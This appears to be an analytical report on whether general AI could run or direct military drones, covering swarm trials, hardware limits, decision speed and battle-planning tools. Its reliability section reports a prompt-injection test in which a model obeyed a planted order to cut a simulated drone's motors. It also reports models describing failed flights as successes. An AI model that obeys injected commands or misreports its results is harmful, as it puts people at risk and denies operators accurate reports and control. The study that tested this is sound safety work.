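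In the DARPA trial, one person wearing a virtual-reality headset supervised 110 drones, along with ground robots and some simulated vehicles, at an army training site. The supervisor chose from a set of prepared tactics, such as searching a building, and software assigned drones to the job. The supervisor's workload, measured by body sensors, often rose above the researchers' overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions continued. Much less is public about the Chinese trial, so its higher drone count does not show that China's technology is better.

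Supervising 110 drones is far easier than judging 110 attacks. If every drone proposed a target and a person took ten seconds to check each one, the last drone would wait more than 18 minutes for a decision. To save time, a commander could approve targets in groups, or mark out an area and let the drones attack any targets they recognised inside it. The commander would remain formally in charge, but the machines would make most of the individual decisions.

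### Military programmes

On September 30, 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own part of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

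The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon aims to nominate a commander by January 7 and have the command operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command also needs legislation from Congress. Despite the name, its mission covers uncrewed weapons in general, so its creation is better evidence of how many drones the Pentagon wants than of how autonomous they will be.

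Swarm Forge is the most relevant American technical programme. It selected 27 participants, and its third round of trials, planned for September 2026, was to include launching several drones from one launcher. Another American programme seeks software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines. DARPA has said the United States could deploy swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027, but nothing on that scale has appeared in public.

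China has focused partly on carrying drones into battle. In November 2024 it unveiled the Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed aircraft that can reportedly carry up to 100 smaller drones more than 4,000 miles. The drones may not be able to coordinate once released, but China's huge drone industry would make it easier to replace any that failed.

Russia and Ukraine develop their systems in combat. Russian developers adapt AI models that Western and Chinese companies have made freely available. Russia plans to produce 130,000 larger drones a year by 2030. Ukraine has at least 200 companies working on military AI. It also has a data advantage because its Delta battlefield system collects information that can train new software, but the data still needs a lot of sorting and labelling, which is slow and expensive.

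### The distance to a swarm that plans for itself

In today's swarms, people set a task and the drones divide it up. A swarm that planned for itself would also decide how to achieve a broad objective and change the plan when something went wrong. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that such a swarm might discover unexpected air defences, send some drones to draw fire, and use the resulting gap to reach the real target.

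Some of the planning already works on a small scale. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes software that gives drones and a ground robot their tasks in ordinary language, follows their progress and redirects them when one finds the target, all under a person's supervision. Better general AI would probably improve this planning a good deal, but it would help less with the other obstacles. A Pentagon official said in 2026 that no single company in Swarm Forge could yet do everything required, and that giving combat drones enough computing power was still hard. Someone at another competitor said the radio links were also hard to get right.

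Samuel Bendett, who studies military robotics at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the components of a true swarm existed but nobody had combined them. He stressed that the drones would need secure communication to share their condition, their route and any movement of the target. Jamming is the main reason for giving each drone more autonomy, but it also cuts the links a swarm needs to coordinate. Coloured wings can help a few drones stay together without radio, but a drone cannot use them to signal to the rest of the group that the target has moved.

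## Could general intelligence run on a weapon or direct it from afar?

An AGI that replans an attack while it is under way could run on the weapon itself, or in a command system on the ground, on a ship or in a large aircraft, directing many simple weapons. Alternatively, an AGI could be used only in the laboratory and the factory, to design weapons, write their software and organise production, and have no contact with the weapons after delivery.

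An AGI on a weapon needs a powerful computer that is small, light and cheap enough to destroy along with the weapon. A command system can use a computer of almost any size, but it needs a link to its weapons that survives jamming. An AGI in the laboratory needs neither, and it hardly matters if it takes an hour to answer. Laboratory use will therefore probably come first, then command, with the weapon itself last. (Whether better design and production would give one country a decisive lead is a separate question.)

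### Size, weight, power and price

Nobody can yet measure what hardware an AGI would need, so the best stand-in is a large current model. The leading American companies do not publish their models' sizes. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They fill 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the easiest way to run the model is on eight top-end AI chips, such as the B300. NVIDIA sells eight B300s as a single server that weighs 168 kg and draws 14.5 kW.

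Researchers who put language models on drones often use the Jetson Orin NX, a small computer from the same company. The prices below are rough, and the flight times are for a drone that draws 100 W and normally flies for 30 minutes.

| | Jetson Orin NX | Eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 16 GB | 2,300 GB |
| Power | About 30 W when working hard | 14,500 W |
| Price | Several hundred dollars | Several hundred thousand dollars |
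| Flight time with it on board | 23 minutes | 12 seconds, if it weighed nothing |

A drone that weighs a kilogram or more needs at least 100 W in total, according to a table in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026). Adding a 30 W computer to a 100 W drone would raise its power consumption by 30% and cut a 30-minute flight to about 23 minutes. A larger drone that draws 1,000 W would lose only about 3% of its flight time to the same computer.

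Very small drones lose much more flight time when they carry a computer. In drones of about 10 grams, the motors use around 95% of the energy. Adding a simple navigation processor to one cut its flight time from about 440 seconds to 340, partly because the processor weighed 5 grams, according to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026). Such a drone could not lift a Jetson, and its total power of about 5 W would be too little to run one.

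The Jetson costs about as much as a basic FPV drone, so carrying one roughly doubles the price. It can still lower the cost per hit, because terminal guidance raises hit rates so much. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, gave figures close to CSIS's in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, adding that elite pilots can reach 70–75% unaided. For example, a $500 drone that hits one time in five would cost $2,500 per hit, while a $1,000 drone that hits four times in five would cost $1,250. But such guidance does not need a language model, and may not need a computer as good as a Jetson, so general intelligence would have to do something more to justify its extra cost.

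Compression alone will not close the gap. Kimi K3 already stores its parameters at about four bits each, so 16 GB would hold only about 1% of them, even with nothing else in memory. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves calculation, but the rest have to stay in memory because the next token may need them. Still, this is a limit of present technology and not of physics, since the human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 W.

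### Small models trained by large ones

Engineers can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. They record the large model's answers to many examples of a task and adjust the small model until its answers are nearly the same. They often train it to match the large model's uncertainty too, so that it labels a blurred shape as probably a truck but possibly a bus, which is more informative than "truck" alone. The small model can end up nearly as good as the large one at that task while storing far less knowledge about everything else.

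A large model can also write the training material. In *OpenFlyV2*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write flight instructions, as well as questions and answers about aerial views. Human reviewers rejected 40% of this material. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the rest, and it matched or beat the much larger GPT-5.5 on four of five tests of understanding aerial images. This is also a modest civilian example of AI working in the laboratory, since GPT-5 helped make the drone's software but took no part in the flights.

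Liu and colleagues tested the small model on what it had been trained to do and did not measure how much general ability it kept. It might describe a building well but fail to infer why an enemy would leave it unguarded. Shrinking a model can also make it worse at flying. In *Exp2VLA* (2026), a larger model reached three kinds of target in 63–68% of attempts, while a very compact one did so in 47% in a simple setting with a single object. The compact model used less memory but was not much faster.

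### Language models that fly drones

Several teams have now flown real drones with models that take instructions in ordinary language. These were civilian experiments without jamming or enemy fire.

| Task | Model and where it ran | Successes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow directions past landmarks | 1 billion parameters, on board | 160 of 300 | New course every 0.1 s |
| Fly to a named object, such as a chair | 2 billion parameters, on board | 13 of 15 | 0.79 s per query |
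| Mixed tasks, including finding and tracking objects | Small model in a layered system, on board | 91 of 101 | 0.032 s per token (2-billion-parameter version) |
| Reach outdoor targets from instructions | Specialised model, on a server | 54 of 200 | 1.85 s per step |
| The same outdoor tasks | GPT-5, in the cloud | 22 of 200 | 2.07 s per step |

The first row is OpenFlyV2. The flights to named objects are from *VLN on the Fly* (2026) and the mixed tasks are from *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026). Success rates from different experiments are weak evidence of which model is best, because finding a chair in an unchanging scene is easier than following directions across a city.

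The last two rows are comparable because Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same tasks in *PAWN* and counted a flight as successful if it ended within 20 metres of the target. Their specialised model succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5. Newer general models would probably do better than GPT-5, but specialised training clearly matters a great deal. The specialised model needed 16.92 GB of memory, slightly more than a 16 GB Jetson has. It succeeded in 56% of simulated flights in unfamiliar places but only 27% of real flights, which is a good reason to distrust results from simulation alone.

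Even short delays are a problem in flight. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres while OpenFlyV2 sets a new course, and about 40 metres while GPT-5 works out one step. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports that compact language models took between 4 and 17 seconds to make one mission decision on another small computer of the kind drones carry. In 17 seconds, the same drone would travel 340 metres. That may be acceptable for choosing a route, but it would be far too slow for steering into a moving vehicle.

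### Directing weapons by radio

A command system avoids the weight problem, and one server can handle many drones if each needs it only occasionally. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had eleven large models command simulated drones. The models gave orders such as "take off" or "fly to this point", and an ordinary autopilot did the flying. Eight of the eleven passed at least 90% of their routine missions with one autopilot program, and seven did so with another. Three small models that ran on a laptop failed most of their routine missions. Model size seems to matter more for commanding a mission than for steering.

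The radio link adds its own delay. A field radio might need about 8 seconds to send one small picture, and a model in the cloud typically takes about 2 more to respond, according to *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026). In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) tested a model small enough to run either in the cloud or on the drone. The cloud took about 0.8 seconds over a good mobile connection but 3.9 seconds over a poor one. The drone's own computer took about 2.7 seconds whatever the connection.

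A drone can save most of this time by interpreting the picture itself and sending only a few words. At the speed of that field radio, a 200-byte message such as "three vehicles, one moving east" takes less than a fiftieth of a second. The drone then needs only good perception, and the reasoning runs on the command system. But the command system has no access to anything the drone leaves out.

None of this helps if a jammer blocks the link entirely. The drone must then follow its last orders, turn back, wait, or decide for itself, and deciding for itself requires the judgement it was supposed to get from the ground. Fibre-optic cable is a partial solution because radio jamming doesn't affect it. An AGI could in principle replace the pilot at the other end, which would remove the need for one pilot per drone, but the drone could still go only as far as its cable.

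An enemy could also jam or hack the links between drones. For that reason, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, suggested to ChinaTalk that one person might oversee perhaps 50 weapons that each fly the last two kilometres alone, without communicating. Such a group would be a salvo rather than a swarm, because the weapons would not coordinate with each other as they attacked.

### A plan made before launch

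The obvious compromise is for a large model to plan the mission before launch and for small models to carry it out. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) describes some research drones that already work roughly this way, with a language model planning at a ground station and a simpler controller on board. The large model can plan slowly and prepare alternatives in case a target has moved or a route is blocked, so the small models need only identify which case applies.

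Ramos Silva and Burke tested part of this idea. They loaded a complete 38-minute mission into the control software, and the simulated flight continued when the program that had started it lost its connection for four minutes. This was easier than surviving jamming, because the test cut off the source of the orders but left the aircraft's own radio working. When large models supervised a long mission as it ran, only three of nine attempts passed.

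A plan also goes out of date. This matters little for an FPV drone that flies for ten minutes, but a long-range drone may be in the air for hours while air defences move. The enemy will look for situations that the planner did not foresee, as in DARPA's radar story. An AGI on the ground could correct the software before the next launch, but it could not update drones that had already lost contact.

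### Which tasks need general intelligence?

A drone needs good perception and fast control to follow a moving vehicle or stay level in the wind. Autopilots correct an aircraft's balance hundreds of times a second, far faster than a large language model can answer. General intelligence is more useful for working out why a bridge is unguarded, or whether an attack still makes sense after the enemy has withdrawn. Most such questions can wait for seconds or minutes, so a computer on the ground can answer them.

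The difficult cases need judgement in the last few seconds before a strike. Suppose soldiers beside a targeted vehicle raise their hands, or an ambulance pulls up next to it. The drone is then low, close to enemy jammers and nearly out of time, so it cannot consult a distant AGI, and narrow software may misinterpret the scene. This is probably the best argument for putting general intelligence on the weapon itself, though the benefit is mostly in sparing people who should not be attacked, rather than in hitting more targets. An army that cares little about killing such people by mistake has less reason to pay for it.

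### RAND on AGI in robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) study what could happen if AGI controlled robots, focusing mainly on hijacking. They warn that an enemy with AGI might take over huge numbers of civilian robots through a software update or a hack. They worry most about robots that move freely, handle objects well and carry enough computing power to run an AGI. The paper is not a forecast of robot warfare, because it leaves out robots that an enemy state builds for its own forces.

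Two of the policies RAND discusses are still relevant to weapons. One is to use narrow software, which an AGI could help to produce, instead of AGI in robots' controllers. RAND's reason is safety, but the limits on weight and power also favour this design. The other is to allow software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations. That would make hijacking harder, but an army that adopted the rule could not send corrected software to drones already in flight.

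Vermeer and colleagues also argue that a robot without the hardware to run a large AGI model is probably less useful to a hijacker who has such a model. This is true only up to a point, because the hijacker could also send simple orders to simple machines. Drones in the war in Ukraine have done a lot of damage with very little computing on board.

### Reliability and obedience

Machines often do worse in the field than in tests. Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, struggled in Syria to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. Its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving, and its remote control had a much shorter range than expected, as *Swords and Shields* recounts. People controlled the Uran-9 remotely, so these were mostly ordinary engineering failures. An AGI would have had the same problems, since it could not have seen farther than the vehicle's camera.

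Other failures are closer to failures of understanding. When OpenFlyV2 failed, it tended to mistake one building for another or turn too far and leave its route. It succeeded in 46% of flights on university campuses, where the buildings look alike, and 56% elsewhere. Bad weather and smoke would presumably make landmarks even harder to tell apart.

An enemy can also cause mistakes on purpose. In civilian tests, stickers on a stop sign were enough to fool a self-driving car. An AGI might see through a trick like that, but a model that understands language can also be deceived with language. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in the material a model reads. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an order to cut a simulated drone's motors. Their software asked the model to confirm before it would comply. Grok 4.20, a model from xAI, confirmed and cut the motors in all ten of its main trials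 when its reasoning mode was off. (The simulated aircraft was on the ground each time.)

Limits outside the model's control worked better. In 110 trials, the researchers told models to fly to a point far outside the permitted area. The models declined 48 times, and a software boundary stopped the other 62 attempts. A weapon could carry a similar boundary, but it works only if the weapon can determine its position. An enemy may jam or fake the satellite signals the weapon relies on for this.

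Models also depart from instructions when nobody is trying to deceive them. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of the target. The models reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. Misleading or ambiguous messages from the control software explain 28 of these false reports, but the other 34 were the models' own errors. In war, a false report can be worse than the failure itself. If a model wrongly reports that it has destroyed a radar, the next aircraft may fly towards a working air defence.

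### People and simple weapons also fail

People make serious mistakes as well. Joshi estimates that average FPV pilots miss about four times out of five. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Landmines, which are simpler than any of these systems, cannot tell a soldier from a child. It would be unreasonable to demand perfection only from AI. If AI-directed weapons eventually make fewer mistakes than the alternatives, their remaining mistakes will be a weak argument against them.

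But a thousand drones running the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand pilots make different ones. An enemy who finds a trick that works on one drone can use it on all of them until someone corrects the software. A low average error rate in peacetime tests could therefore be a poor guide to what happens in a large attack.

### Which designs look practical

The most practical design today is a cheap weapon that runs narrow software on board and follows a plan a large model helped prepare. All its parts exist, and it can keep working when its communications link fails. The large model's orders and reports would still need independent checks.

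Where links are good, a large model could also stay in contact with the weapons during an attack, and it could run nearby. A warship could easily carry and power a server or two, and so could a truck with a generator. A very large uncrewed aircraft such as China's Jiu Tian might carry a server close to the drones it had released, although that would leave less capacity for drones.

An AGI on a small, expendable drone looks much less practical. If it needed as much memory and power as today's large models, engineers would have to cut its memory use about a hundredfold and its power use several hundredfold to fit it on a Jetson. Even then, narrow software would be cheaper, and it already handles most of the flight. Better chips or more efficient models could change this, but fast and fairly accurate attacks do not require an AGI on the drone.

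These limits probably affect attackers somewhat more than defenders. An attacking drone has to carry its computer into enemy territory or keep a radio link open through jamming. A defender can put a heavy server near its radars, run it on mains power and connect it by buried cable, which jammers can't block.

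## How much does faster decision-making help the attacker?

Many arguments for speed in war go back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described fighting as a decision cycle in which a commander observes what is happening, works out what it means (which Boyd called orienting), decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. Boyd argued that the side with the faster cycle usually wins, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. If an artillery battery moves its guns every 20 minutes and the enemy takes 30 minutes to find them and strike, the shells will land after the guns have moved.

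Boyd drew on the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots shot down more Soviet-built MiG-15s than they lost F-86s, although the MiG could climb faster and fly higher. He thought the F-86's better view and hydraulic controls let its pilots notice and react sooner. Many of the American pilots also had more experience than the Chinese and North Koreans they fought, so this is fairly weak evidence for the value of speed alone. Boyd considered orientation the most important step, since a commander who misunderstands the situation only makes mistakes sooner. In his theory, the faster side has the advantage whether it is attacking or defending.

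Later writers imagined decision cycles too fast for people. In 2017 the retired US general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain popularised the term "hyperwar" for fighting in which machines make nearly all the decisions and act on them almost instantly. Some Chinese scholars write about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this might happen in several decades. Thousands of drones on each side would respond to one another along a whole front, and people could change their general instructions but not intervene in each move.

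Scharre thinks competition could push armies in this direction even if they distrust the machines. He cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. The answer depends on the decision. A hasty choice may be better than none when a missile is seconds away, but it is much less attractive when a general is deciding where to send a division.

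### Machines against human pilots

In 2020, an AI beat an F-16 pilot in DARPA's simulated dogfights, the AlphaDogfight trials. Besides reacting fast, it had the advantage that the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, whereas a real pilot has to keep looking. DARPA and the Air Force then put AI in control of a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. It made 21 test flights from December 2022 and flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots were on board but never had to take over during the dogfights. These flights are good evidence that AI can fly combat manoeuvres safely, but not that it flies them better than people, because the Air Force did not disclose who won.

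The American company Shield AI says its software flew several of the Air Force's uncrewed jets in formation on October 26, 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The flight tested coordination more than reaction speed.

A drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 allows a better comparison of speed. An AI-piloted drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in which it faced three former world champions. An AI from the University of Zürich had beaten champions earlier, but TU Delft points out that the Zürich researchers controlled the track and the hardware. In Abu Dhabi the organisers supplied both. The course was two laps through 11 gates in an indoor hall, and the AI had to navigate with a single camera and motion sensors.

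*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delft racing drone whose small neural network sent new commands to the motors 500 times a second. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, so the network could adjust the motors about 100 times in that time. Yet the drone's best official time in the later rounds was 16.59 seconds, 13% less than the best human time of 19.14 seconds. The gain was modest because the motors and the air also limit how quickly a drone can get round a course.

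Crashes also affected the races. The results list no finishing time for any of the three champions in their races against the Delft drone, and none for the drone either in the final. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of their network and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable version completed about 38 of its 43 flights but flew much more slowly.

In the next contest, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). The institute's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. Kim often let it take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, the institute's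 drone hit a gate and could not recover.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the institute's team, said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the drone's camera and that turbulence from another drone could make it lose control. In a separate race between four AI drones, only one finished the course. In war, the enemy would create such disturbances on purpose.

### AI-generated battle plans

Staff work takes minutes or hours, so machines can save more time there than in the cockpit. The US Air Force ran three trials of AI planning tools in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, seven software teams watched crews manage a simulated battle without AI, then had two weeks to build tools to help the crews. The organisers compared the results with and without the tools.

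| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Respond to problems in a battle | Baseline | Twice as many problems handled and three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | Plan operations with several steps | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

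The first trial's results come from an Air Force press release quoted by Breaking Defense, a trade news site. The third trial's results come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account.

For the second trial, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that AI produced plans 400 times as fast as people did. A commander who only wanted a first set of options would get it about 120 times sooner. Neither figure includes the time to check the plans, and Major General Robert Claude said that not all of them would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and noticing them takes more expertise than noticing an absurd plan.

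Henley's official account of the same trial, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements could be true, because people also make many bad plans under time pressure. The larger problem may be the number of solutions. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to check the solutions to a single problem. In practice, the officer would have to rely on software to pick out a few good ones.

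The third trial looks better for AI, but it compared the best tool with typical human performance. People also added the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include them. One participating officer said some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point. These were exercises at an unclassified site, so they are weak evidence of how the tools would cope with an enemy trying to deceive them.

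The Air Force has since tried to connect the separate tools. A two-week experiment reported in June 2026 brought together services developed in earlier trials (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Connecting them matters because a fast tool saves little time if its output then waits for a slow one.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, argues that AI command systems both speed up the old process and redistribute the thinking between people and machines. If so, the speed of the whole system depends heavily on how long people spend questioning what the machines produce.

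### When seconds matter

Deciding faster helps most when the decision takes up most of the available time. Suppose a radar detects an incoming weapon 5 km away.

| Incoming weapon | Time until it arrives | Time left after a 10-second decision | Time left after a 0.1-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 1,000 metres a second | 5 seconds | None | 4.9 seconds |
| Drone at 400 km/h | 45 seconds | 35 seconds | 44.9 seconds |

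The missile hits before the slower crew has decided anything, while an automatic gun still has almost five seconds to fire. Against the drone, the crew has 35 seconds left anyway, so automation makes far less difference. (It would matter more if several drones came at once. A crew that spent ten seconds on each could deal with only four in 45 seconds.)

An attacker's drone flying at 185 km/h, roughly the speed of a Shahed, takes 32 minutes to cover 100 km. If AI cuts the planning from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, as in the second DASH trial, the whole operation takes about 32 minutes instead of 48. That is a useful saving, but the drone flies no faster, so a defender who detects it at a given distance has as much warning as before.

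Attackers can often spend weeks planning and then choose when to begin, while defenders have to react, so slow thinking usually hurts defenders more. Machine speed therefore helps the defender first. Ships have had automatic defences for decades for this reason. In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI to make sense of confusing missile attacks (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

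Faster action has helped defenders before. The retired US general Mark Milley and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt give an example in *Foreign Affairs*. In the American Revolution, they write, Continental troops could fire a volley and then charge across the gap before the British reloaded. By the Civil War, rifles were quicker to load and more accurate, so defenders could hit more of the attackers crossing the same ground.

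Automatic defence has its own risks. Scharre mentions that American Patriot air-defence systems were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. When a machine has a tenth of a second to decide, people have no time to notice that the target is one of their own aircraft.

Attackers gain most from speed when a target is exposed only briefly. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stops for ten minutes and an armed drone is circling five minutes away. A staff that needs 16 minutes to plan the strike will miss the launcher, but one that needs 8 seconds can hit it with almost five minutes to spare. An army defending its own country could use the same method against an invader's artillery.

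### What sets the pace of a campaign

Weisiger thinks an AGI's speed would help less than many expect, because other things, including supply, limit the pace of a war between capable armies. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that an army using AGI would constantly need replacements, and it could fight only as fast as they arrived.

For example, suppose an army has 10,000 drones in stock and receives 500 more each day. If it uses 1,000 a day, the stock lasts 20 days. If better planning lets it find enough targets to use 5,000 a day, the stock lasts just over two days, and after that the army can use only the 500 that arrive each day. The attacks in those two days could be very destructive and might decide a short battle. In a long war, though, factories and supply lines matter more than planning speed.

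Prepared defences also limit the advantage of faster decisions. Weisiger grants that an AGI might find the easiest route through them, but says the route would still be hard. Engineers can clear a minefield only as fast as their equipment allows, even if a machine takes a millisecond to pick the best place to cross. The enemy also adapts. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple netting.

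The trials support Weisiger's view that much of the benefit of speed will come before AGI. The Delft drone's control network had only three layers of 64 artificial neurons. In the second DASH trial, software built in two weeks cut planning from 16 minutes to 8 seconds. An AGI that answered instantly would save only another 8 seconds on that task, less than 1% of the original time.

But this comparison leaves out the time people spend checking the plans. If an officer needs ten minutes to check a plan, the total time is ten minutes and 8 seconds. An AGI that made far fewer mistakes might persuade commanders, rightly or wrongly, to skip most of the checking, which would save much more time than faster calculation. So Weisiger is probably right about reaction speed, but AGI could still speed up planning a good deal by being reliable.

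### Could faster planning exploit gaps in a defence?

The best reply to Weisiger is that the advantage of speed accumulates over a campaign. Armies often lose opportunities because they stop to gather information, write orders and wait for approval. An attacker who did all this in minutes might find a weak point and push through before the defenders could react, then do it again the next day. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* makes a strong version of this claim. It predicts that AI agents will eliminate the pauses that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described. Scale AI sells AI to the military, so it has a commercial interest in making this prediction.

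In *On War*, Clausewitz gave three main reasons for pauses in fighting. Commanders are timid or indecisive, they know too little about the enemy, and defence is stronger than attack, so a side may be strong enough to defend but too weak to attack. AI could reduce indecision and might improve commanders' knowledge. But it would not remove the defender's advantage unless it had already made attack easier than defence, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

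Slow decisions have lost battles. German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on May 13, 1940. The French meant to counterattack that evening, but hesitation and slow movement delayed them until the next morning. By then German tanks were across the river, and they defeated the counterattack. Better and faster French command might have trapped the first German troops across the river before their tanks arrived. In this case, the defenders needed faster decisions more than the attackers did.

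To see when faster decisions help the attacker, suppose a gap opens in a front. The attackers need six hours to plan and three to reach it, while the defenders need six hours to plan and two to fill it.

| Who has fast AI planning? | Attackers arrive after | Defenders arrive after | Who arrives first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 9 hours | 8 hours | Defenders, by 1 hour |
| Attackers only | 3 hours | 8 hours | Attackers, by 5 hours |
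| Both sides | 3 hours | 2 hours | Defenders, by 1 hour |

If only the attackers have the AI, they gain enormously, but that gain comes from their technological lead. If both sides have it, planning takes almost no time, and the result depends on who has less far to travel. Defenders often do, because they can keep reserves behind their own lines and know the roads, but without reserves they will lose the race however fast they make decisions.

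Attackers can improve their chances by making the gap themselves, with forces already waiting nearby. This is probably their best use of fast planning, because they choose the place and have almost no distance to cover. But concentrated forces are easy to see and hit. Weisiger argues that modern firepower means massing anywhere on the battlefield invites destruction. Swarms might avoid this by gathering only in the air, but drones alone can rarely occupy the ground they attack.

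After a breakthrough, the attacker also has to keep moving. When the Allies broke out of Normandy in August 1944, the US Third Army advanced across France so quickly that it ran short of fuel and stopped at the Meuse at the end of the month. Its commander, George Patton, was decisive, but the army could not advance without fuel. An AGI could probably have organised the fuel deliveries better, but the lorries would still have had to drive hundreds of kilometres from the coast.

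### Why command would stay partly decentralised

Scharre notes that armies have platoons, companies and battalions largely because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one. An AGI might plan fast enough to do this. It could then direct a whole army from one headquarters, without losing time as orders pass down through each level.

RAND researchers doubt that this would work. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) conclude that armies should keep using mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. Their reason, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, is that the main limit is a lack of information, not of thinking power. A unit at the front might know that a bridge has collapsed,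 while headquarters knows that enemy reserves are approaching from the north. AI could help both of them think, but each would still know things that the other did not.

Better communications would reduce this difference, so RAND's argument is weaker where links are fast and secure. Near the front, jamming often makes links slow or unreliable. A headquarters that decides in a tenth of a second gains little if the report it relies on is ten minutes old. A local commander, or a machine on the spot, may make a better decision with less computing power.

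Even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, and the enemy will also try to make its information misleading. Burdette and colleagues expect armies to use AI for deception, coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and the movement of real forces. They point out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. An approximate answer is often good enough, but an enemy with cheap decoys can try to create the cases in which approximations fail.

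Armies may not choose the fastest form of command. A separate RAND study of Chinese military writing (2026) found that some researchers in China's armed forces want to give lower-level commanders more freedom, so that decision-making is faster and can continue through disruption. But China's leaders strongly prefer centralised political control, so RAND expects the change to be uneven and incomplete. If a local commander had to wait an hour for permission to act on a plan that AI produced in 8 seconds, the army would lose most of the benefit of faster planning.

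## How does a swarm overwhelm a defence?

A swarm gets through a defence mainly by presenting more targets than the defence can engage. Coordination makes each drone more effective, because fewer of them attack the same target or arrive at the wrong time. In simple mathematical models, numbers can matter a great deal, but how much depends heavily on the kind of fight.

### What coordination adds to numbers

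Drones in a swarm share what they detect, so one drone can attack a target that only another has found. If one drone detects a radar behind a warehouse, whichever drone is in the best position can attack it. Drones in a salvo don't share this data, so the others couldn't act on the detection.

Coordination also prevents duplication. If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, some will choose the same one, so on average they will cover only about 6.5 targets, whereas they would cover all ten by dividing the targets among themselves. People can assign the targets before launch if they already know where they are, so coordinating in flight helps most when targets move or appear unexpectedly.

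Drones that arrive together are harder to stop because a defence needs time for each engagement. In the earlier example, the crew had time to engage only four drones before impact. If every shot hits, that crew can stop twelve drones that arrive a minute apart, but eight get through if all twelve arrive at once. Planners can also make a salvo arrive together by timing the launches well, but drones that communicate can wait for others that the wind has delayed.

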